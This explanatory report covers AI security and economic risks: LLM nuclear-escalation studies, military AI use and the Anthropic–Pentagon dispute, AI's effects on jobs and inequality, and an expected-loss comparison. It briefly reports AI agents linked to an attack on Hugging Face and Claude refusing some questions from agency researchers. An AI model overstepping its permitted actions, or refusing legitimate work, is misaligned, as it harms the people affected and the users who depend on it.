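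The instability of the answers in the CSIS study is a more practical concern for armed forces. All five runs of an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might produce a nuclear threat.

The models' answers also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the study had no human answers for comparison. The study was also limited by its fixed list of options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation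 with conditions.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries. The statement includes no means of inspection, and a government could comply with it while letting software produce both the warning of an attack and the list of possible responses.

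Governments may also be tempted to give up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because a leader then has less chance to back down.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

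The channel addresses a problem that Payne built into his game, in which one side's accident looks like an attack to the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered it, but a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Washington would also have to know about the accident before it could explain it, and OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the July attack on Hugging Face.

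### Targeting and autonomous weapons

Targeting software searches intelligence for people or places to attack and leaves the decision to a person. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Many weapons fall in between. Once an operator has chosen a target, some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves towards it if jamming cuts the radio link.

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In 2026 it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The American military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in that war and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox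 News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. None of these reports shows what the model contributed to a particular strike.

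In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender, an Israeli system that is not a frontier model, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli intelligence officers it cited said they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target and that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the list did reach 37,000, that error rate would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Israel's military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, requiring a human to approve each strike gives little protection when the approval takes about 20 seconds.

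The Pentagon wants to use AI much more widely. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 requires the newest frontier models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* reports plans for AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

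### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Hegseth also ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, according to a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. This conflicted with Anthropic's terms. During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the company agreed to drop all its usage restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

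In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where the law did not yet prohibit it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but said today's frontier models were too unreliable to power them.

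The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the limits could endanger operations and troops. Common Dreams quoted him as saying the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. The Pentagon also argued that law or military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

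Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act against it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth applied the label, ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these actions in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and called the government's supporting record "slim". Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

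| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect | The wider ban stays blocked | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after supposedly identifying it as a saboteur.

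Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington judges used a broader definition of risk and decided that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency. They also cited Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

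The evidence gives much more reason to worry about reliability than about sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, and that Anthropic had fixed the refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings before. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's products were still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

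### Whose use counts as a risk

Anthropic considers a model safer if it refuses to run an autonomous weapon, while the Pentagon considers a model that might refuse to be a hazard.

The same activity can also be treated as a threat or a service, depending on who does it. In his February statement, Amodei listed cyber operations among Claude's uses in American national security. He also said Anthropic defends America's lead, citing its shutdown of cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that had tried to use Claude.

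Official language follows this pattern. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, headed its January strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries and told security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid use of AI.

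AI safety laws mostly exempt military use. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The unsigned framework that circulated in Washington in November, however, would require the military to test AI as strictly as other weapons.

An army may use force lawfully, and its commanders answer to courts and elected governments. These are good reasons to treat it differently from a criminal gang, but they do not make an AI model more accurate. If a model mistakes a school for an arms depot, the children are in equal danger whichever government is using it.

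### Lower standards or existing safeguards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the race for military AI is lowering established safety standards. They work at the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of AI companies. Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

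Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Khlaaf and Myers West say that the United States still settled such limits through elected representatives, regulators and experts. They accuse AI developers of using a supposed race with China to set their own limits instead. One method, which they call "safety revisionism", is to keep engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but give them weaker meanings. Engineers consider a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings, whereas "safety" in AI often refers to a model's alignment or capabilities. A model could therefore pass a company's tests of whether it helps with biological weapons even if nobody has shown that it can identify military targets reliably.

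They also reject average human performance as the standard. AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so a better average score does not make it safe. A tired analyst may misread one photograph, but a flaw in a model could produce the same mistake in every unit that uses it. They add that weak standards also harm national security, because adversaries can exploit the flaws.

The Pentagon's January strategy gives some support to their warning about standards. Its section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). Their doubts about AI's military value seem weaker, since the armed forces kept using Claude even after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. That suggests commanders found it useful, though it could still be unsafe.

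Defence officials have two main replies, one about deterrence and a related one about control. Hegseth's strategy calls for using American strengths against adversaries who do not accept the same constraints. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank close to Trump, says forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Commanders do need to know in advance what their equipment will do, but that also supports Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, because an unpredictable model is hard to plan around whether or not it refuses orders.

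The second reply is that rules already cover military AI. Most countries have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has not joined it but carries out its own legal reviews. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve many such systems, and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

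These rules were written mainly for weapons. A language model that ranks possible targets may not count as a weapon, and its developer may update it several times a year. The Pentagon can also change its directive, and in January Hegseth told officials to align existing AI guidance with the new strategy. For both military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the system. These checks would cover software that weapons reviews may miss, but the 30-day deadline for delivering each new model leaves little time to do them.

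## How AI could harm jobs, wages and equality, and how much it has so far

AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States by mid-2026. But employment of people in their early twenties had fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most, and economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. Decades of research on earlier layoffs show how losing a job harms workers, but nobody has comparably good evidence on how many workers will lose jobs to AI.

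### How automation changes pay and employment

Most jobs combine several tasks. Software may be good at entering a bookkeeper's invoices and reconciling the accounts, but bad at chasing late payers and explaining the results to the owner. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) therefore models automation task by task.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation has a displacement effect because machines take over tasks that people did. This always lowers labour's share of income, the part of total income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Automation also makes production cheaper, and the extra output raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks can also appear that people do better than machines. This is called the reinstatement effect, and it raises both the demand for workers and their share of income.

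A simplified example shows how these effects combine. An economy has 100 workers and a total income of $10 million, split equally among ten tasks. People do six tasks and machines do four, so workers receive $6 million, or $60,000 each, and the machines' owners receive $4 million. The table shows what could happen next if every task still earns an equal share and everyone stays employed.

| What AI does | Total income | Tasks done by people | Workers' share | Average pay |
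|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $10 million | 6 of 10 | 60% | $60,000 |
| Takes over one task, income unchanged | $10 million | 5 of 10 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Takes over one task, income up 10% | $11 million | 5 of 10 | 50% | $55,000 |
| Takes over one task, income up 30% | $13 million | 5 of 10 | 50% | $65,000 |
| Takes over one task while people gain a new one, income up 10% | $11 million | 6 of 11 | 55% | $60,000 |
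| Helps people do their own six tasks, income up 10% | $11 million | 6 of 10 | 60% | $66,000 |

If AI takes over one task and total income rises by 10%, the average worker still earns $5,000 less. Without new tasks for workers, total income would have to rise by 20% for pay to recover. If employers cannot cut pay, perhaps because of contracts or a minimum wage, they can afford only about 92 of the 100 workers at $60,000 each, and the other eight lose their jobs.

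Less productive machines can therefore be worse for workers than very productive ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but add little to output. An example is a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist and annoys callers.

New tasks do not always appear fast enough to make up for lost ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. New jobs may also take longer to appear than old ones take to disappear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares existing firms with new ones in 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998 to explain why job losses show up before job creation. If much of the new work comes from firms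 that do not exist yet, early figures will overstate the eventual net loss, although people will still need jobs in the meantime.

### How many employers use AI

AI can displace workers directly only at firms that use it. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which found that 3.7% of American firms used AI in September 2023. More recently, the survey's figure rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That rise is a better measure of AI's spread than the increase since 2023, because both figures come from the same question, while the longer increase also reflects a change in the question's wording in November 2025.

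In September 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported much higher figures from its own survey, with 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers using AI, according to *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) from the Swedish outlet Realtid. The two surveys cover different firms and use different questions, so the gap between their figures does not measure growth in AI use.

AI use within firms is still limited. In the New York survey, the median service firm said that 17% of its employees used AI, and the median manufacturer said 7%. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said that only about a third of firms' experiments with AI succeed. He blamed poor data and a lack of training, and expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. AI's effect on employment so far may therefore be a poor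 guide to its effect once firms learn to use it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development, for example, is highly exposed.

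Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 by the end, which is 19% less than the 110 in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this 19% gap, but only about half of it is an actual fall in employment. The rest comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

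The gap had been 15% in the data for July 2025. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at using knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at using what people learn from experience. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

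The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and trends in some of the occupations already differed before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, although the result held when the researchers included them.

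Official employer records show a similar pattern, so the Stanford result is not just a quirk of ADP's customers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped employment by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. But Tucker found that hiring began to fall immediately after the release, when very few firms were using AI at work. Some employers may have cut hiring in anticipation, but the speed of the fall also suggests that other factors were involved.

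### Remote work as a rival explanation

An occupation's exposure score is the same whether or not a particular employer has bought any AI. A comparison based on exposure would therefore also attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hit the same occupations at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for both by adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and by excluding technology firms, and the gap remained. The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI because the occupations people can do from home are largely those that a language model can help with.

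In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to working from home, and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new staff are harder to supervise at a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

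They then compared the two explanations using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, a difference in remote-work exposure as large as that between construction carpentry and financial analysis predicted that about 1 in 20 new hires would have shifted from junior to senior by 2025. An equally large difference in AI exposure, also considered alone, predicted a similar shift. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

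Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. It attributes the fall to remote work and AI together. Firms that went remote, it argues, had to break office work into separate, written-down tasks, which later made it easier to hand those tasks to AI.

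Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work and still found a gap. It kept widening until mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end, and remote work does not readily explain why the falls are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson's team counted young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. On this evidence, remote work probably explains a good part of the decline up to 2025. AI's contribution is uncertain but may be growing.

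Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not has the opposite problem. According to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs examined more than 21,000 American firms. Among those that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. AI may have helped these firms expand, but a firm that is already growing can afford more software and more staff. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Lambert and Schindler summarise, linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

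### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If AI were shutting many young people out of work, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for this using the government's monthly household survey, looking at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because graduate unemployment is highest in those months and AI use at work might by then have been common enough to have an effect.

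Unemployment among young US graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). In the previous four summers, it ranged from 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024). The rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no jump in 2026.

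Their result is compatible with the payroll data because the two measure different harms. Suppose 100 graduates want to be programmers, but employers hire only 80 and the other 20 find jobs in shops. Employment of young programmers falls by a fifth, but unemployment does not change. The 20 may still earn much less than they expected. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest increase in their unemployment.

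Graduates were struggling before AI spread. Employ America notes that their unemployment rate was already higher than other working-age people's before the pandemic, and that the gap has widened since early 2021. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has also risen among young people who did not go to college, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. A weak job market for all young people would explain the rise in both groups better than AI does.

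### Layoffs, hiring and pay

Employers increasingly name AI when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks these announcements, counted 120,136 planned job cuts that American employers attributed to AI between January and September 2026. That was about 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). In September, the share was about 9%.

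Most layoffs never appear in a public announcement. American employers lay off or dismiss about 15 million people in nine months, so the cuts attributed to AI come to less than 1% of the total. The reasons employers give are also unreliable, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI rather than that its sales are weak. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told CBS News (*AI job cuts are rising*, 2026) that companies want to cut labour costs while they spend heavily on AI, and that he was not sure AI was replacing the people they cut.

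Hiring is probably a better measure of AI's effect on jobs than layoffs, because layoff counts leave out people who were never offered a job. In the New York Fed's survey, 4% of service firms had laid off staff because of AI in the past six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduces American employment growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces people and adds about 9,000 a month where it helps them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month would come to about 190,000 jobs in a year, and CBS News reports that this loss has raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Building data centres has also created jobs, but these end when construction does and are of little use to people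 such as copywriters who have lost their jobs.

Evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment rather than base pay. A study by Azar and colleagues, also summarised by Lambert and Schindler, found that starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% at exposed firms. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026). Pay usually changes slowly, so a fall in hiring could come before a fall in pay.

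### Two kinds of inequality

AI can widen pay differences among workers or shift income from workers to owners, and either can happen without the other. If AI raised a senior lawyer's pay and lowered a junior's by the same amount, inequality among workers would rise but labour's share of income would not change. If every worker's pay fell by a tenth while profits rose, labour's share would fall but inequality among workers would not change.

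Current evidence points mainly to a gap between young and experienced workers. Goldman Sachs found that the unemployment gap between entry-level and more experienced workers was 0.6 percentage points wider than its pre-pandemic average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women's occupations are on average more exposed to AI than men's. But AI could narrow some gaps. Some economists expect it to open up occupations by letting beginners write code or draft contracts almost as well as experts, which would make beginners more valuable. There is little sign of this so far in entry-level hiring, which is falling in exposed occupations.

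In the task model, owners' share of income rises whenever automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. In the example above, where AI takes over one task and total income rises by 10%, owners' income rises from $4 million to $5.5 million while workers' income falls. The effect on inequality across society depends on who the owners are.

The richest 1% of US households held 32.5% of the country's net worth in the second quarter of 2026, while the poorer half held 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures quoted in *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times. The average household in the top 1% was therefore about 700 times as rich as the average household in the bottom half. Most of this concentration predates generative AI, so it does not measure harm from AI. But it means that profits from AI will go mostly to people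 who are already rich, unless taxes or public ownership redistribute them.

The same article argues that taxes currently do little of this. It cites an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid federal income tax equal to 4.9% of their American profits in 2025, compared with a standard corporate rate of 21%. Companies can legally reduce their tax bills by investing, and these four were investing heavily, so that share may rise when their investment slows.

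### What losing a job costs a worker

The best estimates of lifetime losses come from an earlier period. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were aged 50 or younger and had worked for the same employer for at least three years, and the employers had at least 50 workers and had shrunk by 30% or more. Because these firms cut so many people at once, the men they let go were less likely to be just their weakest employees.

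The men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals cover the 20 years after the layoff and count later losses for less, as economists normally do. A man who had earned $60,000 a year would lose $84,000 if unemployment was low and $168,000 if it was high. Much of the loss comes after he finds work again, because the new job usually pays less.

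Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvanian workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for the rest of a man's life, losing his job at 40 would shorten his life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years. The absolute risk in any single year is small. If 3 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, doubling the rate would raise that to 6.

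These figures may be too high for many people who lose work to AI. Most job losses cost workers much less than the ones in these studies, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, involve little financial hardship because people move quickly to similar jobs. The men in Pennsylvania often lost industrial jobs in towns with few other large employers, while an accountant in a city may have more choice. The young people who currently seem most affected have no long service to lose, but people who start their careers in a weak job market tend to earn less for years afterwards.

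There are also reasons to fear larger losses. A steelworker whose mill closed could look for work at another mill, but if AI can do an accountant's work, it can do it for every employer at once. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that those who, from 2025 onwards, lost jobs highly exposed to AI searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. They searched about five weeks longer if they were 35 or older and three weeks longer if they were younger.

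The survey did not ask whether AI had caused the layoff, so Goldman Sachs inferred the cause from the worker's occupation and industry and from whether the employer had abolished the position. A slump in the technology industry could produce the same result. But the bank found no significant difference for layoffs before 2023, which suggests that something changed for these workers around the time AI spread. It will take many years to learn whether they also suffer lasting losses of income or health.

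### Forecasts of large-scale displacement

Forecasts differ so much partly because they count different things. The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecasts in the table come from IBTimes UK and from NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | Jobs that AI could eliminate in one part of the workforce |
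| Boston Consulting Group | Up to 15% of US jobs within five years | Jobs that AI could eliminate |
| Goldman Sachs | About 9% of US workers (15 million) over ten years | People who leave their current position, including those who find another |
| Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner | 3 million Americans, in one of four scenarios | People out of work at any one time |
| Acemoglu, estimate | Less than 2 to 4% within five years | Net job losses, after counting new jobs |
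| Acemoglu, worst case | US unemployment triples within ten years | People looking for work |

To compare Goldman's 15 million with the 3 million in the scenario by Elmendorf and colleagues, we can estimate how many people would be unemployed because of AI at any one time. If AI displaces 15 million people evenly over ten years, 1.5 million are displaced each year. If each takes six months to find work, about 750,000 are unemployed at once, or roughly 0.5% of the labour force. Reaching 3 million would require an average search of two years. Goldman's forecast is therefore fairly mild as long as displaced workers can find new jobs at about the usual speed.

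Each forecast also depends on an assumption about technology or policy. Goldman Sachs assumes AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Acemoglu's worst case, unemployment of about 12%, assumes governments and businesses do nothing to change course. Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner give no probabilities for their scenarios, which range from modest growth with little job loss to rapid growth with persistently high unemployment. For comparison, they cite estimates that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most people affected will find new work.

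Amodei's forecast goes furthest beyond what anyone has measured. The gap for young workers in the Stanford data grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030, and part of that would be slower growth rather than lost jobs. For his forecast to come true, the effect would have to accelerate, which is possible because AI is improving quickly and firms are still learning to use it. Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

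Many of the forecasters have money at stake, but their interests don't all favour the same forecast. Amodei's warning makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, though it also invites taxes and regulation. Jensen Huang has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", a convenient view for the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and wants public support. Boston Consulting Group sells advice to companies worried about being left behind. Goldman Sachs does business with companies that build and buy AI. University economists usually have less money at stake, but Acemoglu has long argued for steering technology towards helping workers, and a warning about the alternative supports that case. These interests don't show that a forecast is wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to forecasts with stated assumptions.

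A recession could make the effects much worse. Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that firms facing weak demand may automate faster to save on wages, as they have in earlier downturns. More people would then lose their jobs at once, and Davis and von Wachter's figures suggest that each could lose about twice as much in earnings as someone laid off in good times.

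## Comparing the size of security and economic risks

Comparing deaths from an epidemic with wages lost in layoffs requires a common unit and an estimate of how likely each event is. Economists combine these in an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Reasonable inputs can make either risk look much larger than the other, mainly because nobody knows how many people the worst events would kill.

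### How to calculate an expected loss

An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause, summed over the possible events. For two events, A and B:

expected loss = (probability of A × harm from A) + (probability of B × harm from B)

Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a flood that costs $1 million and a 0.1% chance of one that costs $500 million. The small flood adds $100,000 to the expected annual loss and the large one adds $500,000. Most residents will never see the large flood, but it accounts for five-sixths of that loss.

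To add deaths to lost pay, we need to put a money value on a death. American agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently uses this value. The Federal Aviation Administration stresses that the figure is the value of reducing risk, not the value of life itself.

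### An epidemic and a million lost jobs

The comparison below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the median expert estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute, which put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists.

1. The extra probability is 1.5% minus 0.3%, or 1.2% a year.
2. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.
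3. At $14.2 million each, those deaths would cost about $17 billion a year. At the department's 2024 value of $13.7 million, they would cost about $16 billion.

Suppose AI displaces one million workers who each earn $60,000 a year. If each loses 1.4 years' pay, the average that Davis and von Wachter found for mass layoffs when unemployment was low, the loss is $84,000 per worker and $84 billion in total. The assumed wage is slightly below median full-time pay, which was $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Using the median would raise the total to $90 billion.

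With these inputs, the job losses cost about five times as much as the added epidemic risk. If the epidemic killed 10 million people instead of 100,000, the extra expected deaths would rise to 120,000 a year and would cost about $1.7 trillion, twenty times as much as the job losses.

### Which assumption decides the result

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Added epidemic risk, per year | One million lost jobs |
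|---|---|---|
| None | $17 billion | $84 billion |
| A death costs $7.9 million | $9 billion | $84 billion |
| A death costs $18.5 million | $22 billion | $84 billion |
| AI adds 0.4 percentage points of risk instead of 1.2 | $6 billion | $84 billion |
| Workers lose their jobs when unemployment is above 8% | $17 billion | $168 billion |
| Each worker loses only $20,000 | $17 billion | $20 billion |
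| The epidemic kills 2.5 million | $426 billion | $84 billion |
| The epidemic kills 10 million | $1.7 trillion | $84 billion |

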